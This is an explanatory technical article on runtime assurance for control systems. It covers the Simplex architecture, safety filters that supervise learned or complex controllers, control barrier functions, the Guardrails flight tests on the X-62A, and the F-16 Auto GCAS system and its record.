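Suppose a team that spends its whole budget on one program has a 90% chance of completing a mission without a failure. If it writes three versions instead, each gets a third of the effort and has only a 0.9³, or 73%, chance. A majority vote among the three succeeds 82% of the time, which is worse than the single program. Even the 82% figure depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption that the experiments on multiple versions showed to be too optimistic.

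The team does better if it can check each result and use another program when the check fails. It does best when that other program is much simpler:

| How the team spends the same budget | Chance that the essential function works |
|---|---|
| One program | 90.0% |
| Three equally complex programs with a majority vote | 81.9% |
| Two equally complex programs with a perfect check | 96.4% |
| One complex program, one a tenth as complex, and a perfect check | 99.6% |

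In the last row, the complex program receives only half the effort and has an 81% chance of working throughout, so users more often get only the basic service. Foo notes that Sha admits independent failures and perfect checks are hard to achieve in practice. The formula is also an assumption, so the table supports the general direction of the argument more than any particular percentage.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the principle with sorting. Bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, is easy to verify but slow. For a million items it may need about 500 billion comparisons, while a fast method needs about 20 million. Engineers can still use a fast program they cannot verify if a small verified component lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, and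 then checks that every neighbouring pair is in order. The check takes about a million comparisons. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The result is always correct, and developers can replace the fast program as often as they like.

Nobody can check in the same way whether 2 m/s² is the right acceleration for a machine. Sha's filter therefore accepts a command as long as the backup controller could still stabilize the machine afterwards.

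Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Sha considers these laws simple because engineers understood them so well, and he recommends that the normal controller keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. A company that upgrades its products may therefore already have a good backup in the previous controller, although that controller has to suit the new machine and only helps in states from which it can recover.

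### From the laboratory to the X-62A

Simplex did not become popular straight away, despite demand for safer upgrades. The Software Engineering Institute's *A Technical History of the SEI* (2016) lists three prototypes: the pendulum, a Navy-funded diving control system, and a study of advanced F-16 manoeuvres in a Lockheed Martin simulator. It also claims that the F-22 and F-35 fighters apply Simplex principles, but does not explain which aircraft functions use them. The SEI developed Simplex, so this is an account of its own success.

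Lockheed Martin also worked on a version of Simplex for military avionics. *INSERT* (Calloni, DelPrincipe and colleagues, 1999) reports that developers could start with a reliable basic algorithm, wrap it in the architecture, and then safely add new functions "with minimal testing". The paper envisions writing an aircraft's whole flight program this way, a little at a time. But in 2008 Crenshaw wrote that developers had found Simplex difficult to use because it was not clear what kinds of problems it solved.

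Learned controllers have made the problem more pressing because developers train a controller in simulation, try it on the real machine, and then use the results to train it again. The clearest example is the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It can imitate how other aircraft fly, and machine-learning programs began flying it in December 2022.

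One of the programs came from Air Combat Evolution, a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) project to automate close-range air combat. The project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software, an average of almost 4,800 per flight. By the end, the machine-learning pilot was flying mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

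AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that programs from DARPA and from its own project made 12 flights in the first two weeks. Engineers could swap one program for another in minutes, and pilots sometimes tested both within hours of each other. An official from the laboratory's project said that his team could fly a program, update it with the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. He credited this to the design of the aircraft's "safety trip system". DARPA's programme manager estimated that the aircraft's recent upgrade had brought forward full-scale flight testing of such software by at least a year.

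The safety pilots on board could disengage the learned pilot independently of its software. In runtime assurance terms, they served as both monitor and backup controller. According to Kohler, they never had to disengage it during the dogfights. He also explains that high risk and the lack of such independent control had previously kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 mph, fast enough to cover that distance in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited for a collision to become obvious would have reacted too late, so the team also prepared by flying defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose attacks.

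These flights are good evidence that independent supervision lets developers change a controller quickly. They are weaker evidence about automatic filters, because a trained test pilot can judge situations that no written rule covers. The number of changed lines also doesn't show how much verification the team avoided. Flight-critical software may include much more than the learned controller, and a neural network can change completely while its code stays the same.

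More of the supervision may become automatic. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* describes later tests in which engineers installed another supplier's program and evaluated constraints meant to keep AI systems within limits set by the operator. In a parallel campaign, the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts of a real target over eight flights. The two campaigns took about three months in total. The Air Force attributed this speed to the aircraft's modular design and a joint government and industry team, so the constraints cannot explain all of it.

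### Which changes leave the proof valid

Developers can avoid repeating the verification only for the filter, and only if they change nothing outside the primary controller. The filter's proof covers every possible command, so it stays valid if they retrain the controller's network, enlarge it or give it a different goal.

A change to the machine or its surroundings, however, can invalidate the proof, because the proof depends on assumptions about both. Suppose a filter is designed for a car that can brake at 5 m/s², so it starts braking 40 m from a wall when the car is travelling at 20 m/s. The table shows how fast the car would hit the wall if somebody made one change without updating the filter.

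| What changes | Example | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | a heavy trailer reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 8.9 m/s |
| Actuators | new brakes take 0.3 s to respond | 7.7 m/s |
| Sensors | a new sensor reports the wall 2 m too far away | 4.5 m/s |
| Timing | the filter runs every 0.5 s instead of every 0.1 s and starts braking at 32 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Operating area | the car drives on a slippery road that halves its braking | 14.1 m/s |

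None of these changes alters the primary controller or the filter's code, so an engineer who compared only the code would find nothing to verify again. A mismatch of this kind led to the 2011 US recall of more than 1.5 million vehicles, according to CPS-VO's *CRII*, the description of a research project on safe upgrades. A physical part of the transmission had been upgraded, and the software did not properly account for the change.

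Assumptions can also fail when nobody has chosen to change anything. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that damage to the machine may alter its dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose combining Simplex with control methods designed to tolerate physical faults.

A proof that covers any braking deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² would still hold on the slippery road and with the trailer, but the filter would have to start braking 80 m from the wall even on a dry road.

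An update to the primary controller's software can also invalidate the proof if it and the filter are not properly separated. According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the designers have assumed. An update that writes into the filter's memory violates the first condition, and one that overloads a shared processor may violate the second.

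To guard against software faults, the 1995 design normally gave each subsystem its own area of memory. The backup controller, which Sha and colleagues call the safety unit, had higher priority on the processor than the software it supervised, so it could interrupt a new controller stuck in an endless loop and act on time. All communication between the supervised software and the rest of the system went through the safety unit, so a new version could not bypass it.

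Separation is harder when the two parts share more than a processor. If an update improves the program that recognizes obstacles, and the filter uses the same program, the update also changes the information the filter receives about obstacles. An update may also give the machine new abilities. The proof for the car assumed that it only moves forwards. If new software lets it reverse, it can hit something behind it, because the filter doesn't check there.

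Every update therefore still needs some impact analysis. The developer has to show that the change affects only the primary controller and that the new version's commands still pass through the filter before reaching the machine. This takes much less work than verifying the new controller, and if the controller is well separated from the rest of the system, the analysis may be nearly the same for every update.

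### Why a worse controller still adds risk

A new version of the controller can make the machine less safe even if the filter and its proof have not changed. Suppose the old version needed the filter to prevent an accident once in 10,000 hours, and the new one needs it once in 100 hours. The machine now makes 100 times as many emergency stops, some of which could cause other accidents. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the filter is faulty, the limit on the accident rate given by Littlewood and Rushby's multiplication rises from one in 10 million hours to one in 100,000 hours.

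Frequent updates make it harder to know the controller's rate. In four months, 1,000 machines can demonstrate a rate of one in a million hours only if the software stays the same throughout. If the developer releases a new version every month, each version completes only about 730,000 hours. Even a perfect record then shows only that the rate is below one in 240,000 hours. With the same filter, the limit on the accident rate is one in 240 million hours, about four times the target of one in a billion.

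The developer can justify adding up the hours of several versions only if the changes between them did not make the controller worse. Showing that takes analysis and testing that the filter was supposed to make unnecessary. Hobbs and colleagues may therefore be right about the filter's verification, but a developer with a very strict safety target could still have work to repeat after each update.

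A developer can at least find the worst updates quickly by installing each update on a few machines first and counting how often the filter intervenes. With 100 machines running continuously, the filter would intervene about once every four days with the old version in the example, but 24 times on the first day with the new one. The developer could go back to the old version that evening. A smaller deterioration takes longer to notice. If the new version were only twice as bad as the old one, the developer would see about 14 interventions in a month instead of 7, and some of the difference could still be due to chance.

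## Faster onboard computation and gentler intervention

Runtime assurance was in demand before it became popular. Sha's group worked on safe upgrades in the early 1990s, and the US Air Force began its initiative for adaptive controllers in 2004. But early filters had two practical drawbacks. Engineers had to work out the safe set before the machine ran, which they could do only for fairly simple machines, and the filter intervened by switching abruptly to the backup controller.

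When no formula describes the safe set, engineers can store a table that records whether each state is safe. But with eight variables and 100 values for each, the table takes more than a million gigabytes, even at one bit per state. Engineers can instead use a simple shape that fits inside the safe set. For the motor-driven machine with the short proof, the states with V below 1 form an ellipse that covers 69% of the square of permitted states.

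Simple shapes tend to cover less of the largest possible safe set as the number of variables grows. A circle that just fits inside a square fills 79% of it, but the eight-dimensional equivalent fills only 1.6% of its cube. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because the largest possible safe set would not fill the cube either. Still, a small stored set causes many nuisance interventions.

### Simulating the backup manoeuvre

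A filter that simulates the backup manoeuvre in every cycle does not need to store the whole safe set. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the simulation runs for a fixed time. The filter passes the primary controller's command only if the simulated machine obeys the safety rules throughout and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states where the backup controller can keep it indefinitely.

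Engineers can often find a backup set from what they know about the machine. A car can stand still, and an aeroplane can circle in clear air. A spacecraft inspecting another can coast around it on an ellipse, as long as its relative speed suits its position.

In the units that Hobbs and colleagues use for the car, the wall is at position 0 and the car can accelerate or brake at up to 1. The backup set contains the states in which the car is standing still or moving away from the wall. To check a command, the filter simulates full braking from the predicted state, so it doesn't have to calculate the highest safe speed. If the predicted state is position −2 and speed 1, the car would stop at −1.5, so the filter allows the command. If the speed were 2.5 instead, the car would hit the wall after one second, still moving at 1.5, so the filter would reject the command.

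A simulation is also easier to adapt than a stored set. If a trailer weakens a car's brakes, engineers only have to change the braking value in the simulation, whereas they would have to recalculate a stored set. Someone still has to notice the change and measure the new value.

The simulation can miss obstacles because it usually checks only separate moments. A car at 20 m/s covers 2 m in a tenth of a second, so a narrow post could fall between two checked positions. To reduce this risk, engineers can use shorter steps or add a margin around obstacles. Long simulations are also more sensitive to errors. If the measured heading of an aircraft is wrong by 1°, the predicted position is off by 3.5 m after 200 m of flight, but by 350 m after 20 km. Engineers can shorten the simulation by calculating a larger backup set in advance, so they have to decide how much to calculate beforehand and how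 much to leave to the onboard computer.

### Bounding the effect of disturbances

A single simulation is accurate only if the machine behaves exactly as modelled. To allow for gusts or uncertain brakes, the filter needs the reachable set at each moment of the backup manoeuvre. It cannot find this set by trying every disturbance. If six disturbances can each take their highest or lowest value, there are 64 combinations at any moment and about 10¹⁸ sequences over ten moments.

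*Mixed monotonicity* avoids this search. The method encloses the reachable set in a box, which gives a lowest and a highest value for each variable. Engineers separate the influences that increase each variable from those that decrease it, then write one equation for its lower limit and another for its upper limit. A model with eight variables therefore becomes one with 16, but the larger model contains no unknown disturbances, so the computer needs to simulate it only once.

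Suppose a car is 60 m from a wall and approaching it at 20 m/s, and its brakes could deliver anything from 4 to 5 m/s². The car's speed is lowest when braking is strongest. The remaining distance is shortest when speed is highest, so the equation for the shortest distance uses the upper limit on speed.

| Time | Speed | Distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 60 m |
| 1 s | 15 to 16 m/s | 42 to 42.5 m |
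| 2 s | 10 to 12 m/s | 28 to 30 m |
| 3 s | 5 to 8 m/s | 18 to 22.5 m |
| 4 s | 0 to 4 m/s | 12 to 20 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 10 to 20 m |

The whole box stays clear of the wall, so braking from this state is safe for any permitted brake strength. But the box also contains states that cannot occur. For example, after two seconds it includes a speed of 10 m/s with 28 m left, but a car that had braked hard enough to slow to 10 m/s would still have 30 m left. Such states can cause nuisance interventions.

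Engineers can reduce this excess by describing the machine with different variables. In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022) obtained much tighter limits for a spacecraft by replacing its rotation rates with its angular momentum. They also explain that almost any system has a best pair of equations for its limits, but that finding this pair usually means solving a difficult optimization problem at every step. In practice, engineers derive a good pair by hand for each kind of machine.

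### Computation times on embedded hardware

Abate and colleagues tested their filter at the Georgia Institute of Technology on a platform that floats on compressed air and turns almost without friction, like a spacecraft. A person with a joystick tried to point the platform's laser into a ring about 5.5 m away, and the filter had to keep the beam out. In each cycle, the filter assumed that the joystick command would last for 0.6 s, then simulated 15 s of the backup manoeuvre. The laser stayed out of the ring throughout the test.

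In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (unmanned aerial vehicles), Llanes, Abate and Coogan ordered two flying 700-gram quadrotors to the same point, and their filter kept the quadrotors apart. The filter corrects commands instead of switching controllers, so its time in the table includes calculating the correction.

| | Spacecraft platform | Two quadrotors |
|---|---|---|
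| State variables | 5 | 8 |
| Onboard computer | Speedgoat | Jetson TX2 |
| Length of the prediction | 15.6 s | 1 s |
| Boxes checked per cycle | 156 | 9 |
| Computation time | about 1 ms on average | most often 2.5 to 3 ms |
| Length of a control cycle | 100 ms | 10 ms |

Both filters had plenty of time to spare, and the quadrotors' filter could have run at up to 250 cycles a second. The moment that matters most changes little from one cycle to the next, so Llanes and colleagues saved time by concentrating the nine boxes around that moment from the previous cycle.

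These measurements support the claim that fast computation had made such filters practical by 2022, when both papers appeared. They are not independent confirmation, because both papers share authors with the article by Hobbs and colleagues. They also don't show how much of the speed came from better computers. Llanes and colleagues describe reachable sets as generally requiring too much computation for real-time use and credit mixed monotonicity with making it possible, so at least part of the advance was mathematical. Predicting a single manoeuvre without accounting for disturbances was practical earlier, and Auto GCAS did this when it entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

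The quadrotor test was also easier than outdoor flight. Cameras around the room measured the positions of the two quadrotors, which had to stay in one vertical plane. The filter allowed for unexpected sideways accelerations of only 0.0000005 m/s², about a twenty-millionth of gravity. A gust of wind would cause far more acceleration than that, so the test is good evidence about computing speed but not about protection from disturbances.

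The times also do not carry over to much larger machines. Simulating the box takes little extra work for each added variable, but the quadrotors' filter also evaluates its safety function at every corner of the box, and each added variable doubles the number of corners. Eight variables give 256 corners, and the 40 variables of a robot with 20 joints would give about a trillion.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

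Simulation makes it easier to decide when to intervene, but a switching filter still replaces the whole command. Hobbs and colleagues note that such sudden changes can wear out actuators, interrupt other equipment on board and make passengers uncomfortable.

A filter based on a control barrier function changes the command gradually. The barrier function h reaches zero at the boundary of the safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

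dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

The designers choose α, which must be zero when h is zero and increase as h increases. This lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly near the boundary, and not at all on the boundary. With α(h) = h, if h is 3 now, it will be at least 1.1 after one second and 0.15 after three, and it can approach zero but never fall below it.

The filter then looks for the permitted command closest to the one the primary controller requested. For a machine whose state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u under the command u, it solves this problem in every cycle:

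minimize ‖u − u_des‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u ∈ U.

Here u_des is the requested command, U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out, and ∇h describes how h changes with each state variable. The condition is linear in u, so if the actuator limits are simple ranges, the problem is a *quadratic program*, a standard type that computers solve quickly. Solving it took about half a millisecond on the quadrotors.

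When there are several commands, the filter can spread the correction among them. Suppose a controller requests 1 for one actuator and 0 for another, and safety requires their sum to be at most 0.5. Reducing the first command to 0.5 would be enough, but the filter outputs 0.75 and −0.25 because they are closer to the request overall.

For the car approaching the wall, the barrier function is h = −2x₁ − x₂², where x₁ is the position and x₂ the speed. The position changes at the rate x₂ and the speed at the rate u, so

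dh/dt = −2x₂ − 2x₂u.

With α(h) = h, the condition becomes

u ≤ h / (2x₂) − 1.

The table shows what happens at position −2 when the primary controller requests full acceleration, u = 1. The last column gives the result for a switching filter that checks every 0.1 time units.

| Speed | h | Highest permitted u | Barrier filter applies | Switching filter applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.75 | 1 | 1 |
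| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | −0.42 | −0.42 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 0.76 | −0.79 | −0.79 | 1 |
| 1.9 | 0.39 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Between speeds 1.8 and 1.9, the switching filter's command jumps from full acceleration to full braking. The barrier filter's command changes only from −0.79 to −0.90.

The same difference appears over time. Suppose the primary controller of a car with 5 m/s² brakes keeps asking to hold 20 m/s. If the barrier function is the spare room m (the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance), and it may fall by at most m per second, the two filters behave as follows:

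| Time | Switching filter: distance, speed, braking | Barrier filter: distance, speed, braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m, 20 m/s, none | 60 m, 20 m/s, none |
| 1 s | 40 m, 20 m/s, 5 m/s² | 40.6 m, 18.2 m/s, 3.0 m/s² |
| 2 s | 22.5 m, 15 m/s, 5 m/s² | 24.1 m, 14.6 m/s, 4.1 m/s² |
| 3 s | 10 m, 10 m/s, 5 m/s² | 11.6 m, 10.3 m/s, 4.5 m/s² |
| 4 s | 2.5 m, 5 m/s, 5 m/s² | 3.6 m, 5.7 m/s, 4.7 m/s² |

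The barrier filter is gentler because it starts braking 20 m earlier. Engineers often call such filters minimally invasive, but the term refers to the size of the correction. Hsu and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that overrides only commands that would immediately take the machine out of the largest safe set. By that standard, the barrier filter intervenes too soon, since the car could safely hold its speed for another second. Designers can delay the intervention by letting m fall faster. If it may fall by 10m per second, braking begins at 42 m and builds up almost as suddenly as with a switch.

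Work on barrier filters coincided with the rise of runtime assurance. A 2014 conference paper cited by Llanes and colleagues applied quadratic programs of this kind to adaptive cruise control. Car makers have reason to prefer them for this use, since drivers would hardly tolerate a cruise control that alternated between cruising and emergency braking.

### When the command acts too late

The filter can use a barrier function only if the command immediately affects the function's rate of change. The distance to the wall alone would not work for the car, because it changes at a rate equal to the speed, and an acceleration command needs time to alter the speed. The function −2x₁ − x₂² works because it includes the speed.

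Sometimes adding the speed isn't enough. A quadrotor that hovers level must tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so neither more thrust nor a faster roll has any immediate effect on its sideways acceleration. Llanes and colleagues solved this by combining a barrier function with the simulated backup manoeuvre. Their backup controller makes the two quadrotors behave as if springs and friction held them at a safe separation. The filter simulates this manoeuvre for one second, finds when the box of possible states lies deepest inside the backup set, and uses that depth as the barrier function.

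The quadratic program then requires a calculation of how the depth would change with the present state. The filter computes how each of the box's 16 limits changes with each of the eight state variables, which adds 128 quantities to the simulation. This extra computation lets the quadrotors leave the small backup set as long as they can still return to it, and the backup controller usually never has to take over.

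### Guardrails on a modified F-16

Those extra quantities become expensive for machines with many variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, present a filter that does without them and without a quadratic program. Their system, Guardrails, simulates the backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way, including a margin for ending in the backup set. It then mixes the two commands:

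command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

The designers choose β. When βh is 3, the pilot's command has 95% of the weight and the backup command has the rest. When βh is 0.7, the two have about equal weight, and when the margin h is zero, only the backup command remains.

Suppose a pilot near a forbidden area commands a roll towards it at 40° a second, while the backup manoeuvre would roll the aircraft away at 20° a second. If the filter gives the two commands equal weight, the aircraft still rolls towards the area at 10° a second. As the margin shrinks, the filter gives the backup command more weight, and when that weight reaches two thirds, the commands cancel out. The pilot can therefore fly along the edge of the permitted region, whereas a switching filter would repeatedly take over.

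Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails in September 2024 on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that had earlier flown machine-learning pilots. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180° turn. At 200 m/s and a 60° bank, this turn has a radius of about 2.4 km and takes 37 s, so the filter has to predict much further ahead for the X-62A than for a small quadrotor. The filter's model had eight variables and treated the aircraft as a point.

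In five flights covering 14 test points, pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor (the force on the pilot in multiples of gravity). In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between the limits, and the pilot always kept some control. In another, the pilot commanded hard rolls towards a forbidden area for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft kept flying parallel to its edge. According to Singletary and colleagues, no one had previously reported using a filter based on control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

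They count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured load factor exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails only capped the command for this limit, and the real actuators overshot in a way the simplified model did not predict. The aircraft also bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, because the weight λ kept rising and falling. Guardrails also began to intervene relatively far from the floor. A steeper change in λ could reduce the bouncing but would leave the pilot less control near the limit.

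The flights show that a smooth filter can work on a fast aircraft with a human pilot who is trying to defeat it. They did not test the filter with a machine-learned controller, although the method handles commands from either in the same way. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops safety technology for robots, so he has a commercial interest in the result.

### Barrier functions under actuator limits

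The filters differ in what the onboard computer has to do and in what engineers have to design beforehand:

| Filter | Intervention | Work in each cycle | Work before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch with a stored safe set | abrupt | predict one state and look it up | backup controller and a large safe set |
| Switch with simulation | abrupt | simulate the backup manoeuvre | backup controller and a small backup set |
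| Barrier function given by a formula | gradual | solve a quadratic program | a valid barrier function |
| Barrier function from simulation | gradual | simulate the manoeuvre and its sensitivities, then solve a quadratic program | backup controller, a small backup set and α |
| Guardrails | gradual, with some oscillation | simulate the manoeuvre and mix two commands | backup controller, a small backup set and λ |

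A barrier function given by a formula needs no simulation, but finding a valid one is the hardest item in the table. The function is valid only if, at every state in the safe set, at least one command within the actuators' limits satisfies the barrier condition. This is easy to check for the car, where the condition is u ≤ h / (2x₂) − 1. Since h is never negative in the safe set, full braking always satisfies it.

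Suppose, however, that the designers assumed a braking limit of 1 and the car can manage only 0.5. At position −2 and speed 1.5, the filter calls for braking of 0.42, which the car can deliver. But the car needs a distance of 2.25 to stop and has only 2, so it will crash whatever the filter does. The problem shows up only a moment later, when the required braking exceeds 0.5 and the quadratic program has no solution.

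Singletary and colleagues write that systematic methods exist for constructing safe sets when the commands have no limits. Real actuators always have limits, and the general method then requires solving a differential equation, which takes too much computation as the number of variables grows. The same obstacle limited stored safe sets. A barrier function given by a formula makes the intervention smoother, but engineers still have to find a large safe set first.

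Simulating a backup manoeuvre avoids the search, because the backup command is always within the actuators' limits and shows that at least one safe command exists. The backup controller and the length of the simulation limit the size of the resulting safe set. Approximations can also leave the quadratic program without a solution. Llanes and colleagues replace the exact minimum over the box's corners with a smooth estimate, because the program needs a function without kinks. If an inaccurate estimate makes the program fail, their filter switches to the backup controller.

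## Experience and standards in aviation

Pilots tested Guardrails on a single modified F-16. A cruder filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), has protected ordinary F-16s since autumn 2014. It switches abruptly to a fixed backup manoeuvre. Its record shows how runtime assurance performs in daily use.

### Why pilots fly undamaged aircraft into the ground

In a hard turn, a fighter pilot can weigh nine times as much as usual. Blood drains from the brain, and the pilot may pass out. In cloud, pilots can also lose their sense of direction, because the inner ear gets used to a steady bank and stops registering it. Others concentrate so hard on another aircraft that they forget the ground. Engineers call the resulting crash of an undamaged aircraft *controlled flight into terrain*.

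Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, states on its *Auto GCAS* page that such crashes account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. DefenceTalk reports 34 such crashes of Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory had studied automatic recovery for nearly three decades before it reached the fleet. They developed the present version in response to the Secretary of Defense's order to cut accidents by 75%. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *symposium presents case study in saving lives* traces that version to 2005, when the Defense Safety Oversight Council took an interest. Air Combat Command cites an estimate that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 in aircraft.

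Flight tests of Auto GCAS ended in autumn 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the formula for failure-free tests, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 560 recoveries would fail, provided the test dives resembled real ones. The system is needed only when the pilot has already failed, so even a much less reliable version would have saved lives, though the same result would be poor for a system that had to work on every flight.

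On 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g (the date is from *Fruits of Labor* in Air & Space Forces Magazine). Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the average speed of its fall, it would have hit the ground in little more than three seconds. The pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

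### How many aircraft the system has saved

The latest official count is in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023), an article by the Air Force Research Laboratory's press office. It credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft, one of which presumably carried two people. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the same figures as minimums.

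Deciding whether the system saved an aircraft requires judging what would have happened without it, and experts have disagreed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with F-22s. In 2016, a disoriented pilot heard the system's warning 1,540 feet above the sea and recovered by himself. In 2020, the system pulled a disoriented pilot's aircraft out of a dive over Alaska. In 2021, it took over from a pilot who was searching for another aircraft and had not noticed the dive towards the ocean. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves. Lockheed Martin, citing guidance from a Department of Defense safety office, counted only the one in Alaska.

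The count of 12 F-16 saves in almost nine years is at least plausible. That is 1.4 a year on only part of the fleet, compared with 2.6 crashes a year between 1992 and 2004, when there were 34. The number of F-16s and the way pilots flew them also changed in the meantime. Comparing crash rates in aircraft with and without the system would provide stronger evidence, because nobody would have to judge each dive separately.

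### How Auto GCAS decides when to pull up

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from its navigation equipment and the height of the ground from a digital map. According to Edwards Air Force Base, it scans the terrain around the aircraft and along its projected path. It then predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps full control until the predicted path enters that buffer. The system then rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and returns control when the aircraft will clear the terrain.

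The aircraft has to roll upright first because lift from its wings acts towards the top of the cockpit. If it pulled 5 g while upside down, it would dive more steeply.

A simplified calculation shows how much height the recovery needs. Suppose the aircraft flies at a constant speed v in a dive at an angle γ, and pulls n times the force of gravity as soon as its wings are level. During the pull, it loses a height of

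(v² / g) × ln((n − cos γ) / (n − 1)),

where g is 9.81 m/s². The F-22 that dived towards the ocean in 2021 gives a rough check. The system took over when the aircraft was flying at some 800 mph (358 m/s) with its nose 42° down. For a 5 g pull, the formula gives a loss of 811 m, and the aircraft actually lost about 850 m. The close match may be partly luck, since the calculation ignores any roll and the F-22 may not have pulled exactly 5 g.

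The F-16 system always uses the same manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance and pilots know what to expect. A related system that prevents collisions between aircraft considers nine manoeuvres, and experimental versions for small drones, cargo aircraft and other less capable aircraft may consider three or more. An aircraft that cannot climb steeply enough to clear a mountain may still be able to turn away from it. Having several options can also reduce nuisance interventions, because the system can wait until only one would still work.

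### The 1.5-second criterion

An attentive pilot may dive towards the ground on purpose and pull up in time. To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until after such a pilot would have pulled up, so its designers needed to know how late that could be.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and load factors. They started a recovery when the approach became uncomfortable, then rated its timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The researchers measured timing by the *time available*, which is zero when a recovery started at that moment would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that a recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

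The system therefore has to act within a narrow band of heights. The table gives this band for an aircraft flying at 250 m/s over flat ground, assuming the roll takes two seconds.

| Dive angle | Height lost while rolling | Height lost while pulling up | Lowest height for a safe start | Height 1.5 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 44 m | 6 m | 50 m | 82 m |
| 30° | 250 m | 210 m | 460 m | 647 m |
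| 45° | 354 m | 450 m | 804 m | 1,069 m |
| 60° | 433 m | 750 m | 1,183 m | 1,508 m |

In a 45° dive, the band is 265 m deep, and a safety buffer of 50 m uses only 0.3 seconds of the permitted time. In a 5° descent, the band is only 33 m deep, and the same buffer would make the system act 2.3 seconds early, which counts as a nuisance. Errors in the terrain map matter more in shallow descents for the same reason. Pilots can therefore choose between a normal mode and a less protective one with minimal buffers for low-level flying.

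### Why preventing collisions came last

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's main requirements in order of priority, with preventing collisions at the bottom:

| Priority | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | Do not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Let the pilot interrupt the manoeuvre. |
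| 2. Do not interfere | Do not activate during landings. Let the pilot switch the system off and choose the level of protection. |
| 3. Prevent collisions | Recover when the predicted path meets the terrain plus its buffer, and stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it. |

A system designed only to prevent collisions with the ground would intervene during every landing. Near a tanker aircraft, a sudden 5 g pull could cause a mid-air collision. If the navigation equipment wrongly reported which way was up, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and does not intervene if any of that equipment has failed.

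This caution leaves gaps in protection. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs with Auto GCAS before the end of 2028. Lawmakers pressed for this after one of the aircraft disappeared during training in January 2026. The air force says a computer failure could have caused the crash. Auto GCAS would have stayed inactive if it relied on that computer.

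According to Hobbs and colleagues, the order of priorities was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. False recoveries could easily have outnumbered real ones. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, and it had made 12 saves by mid-2023, which is at most about one save per 350 aircraft-years of service. If each aircraft had made one false recovery a year, pilots would have seen about 350 false recoveries for every real one.

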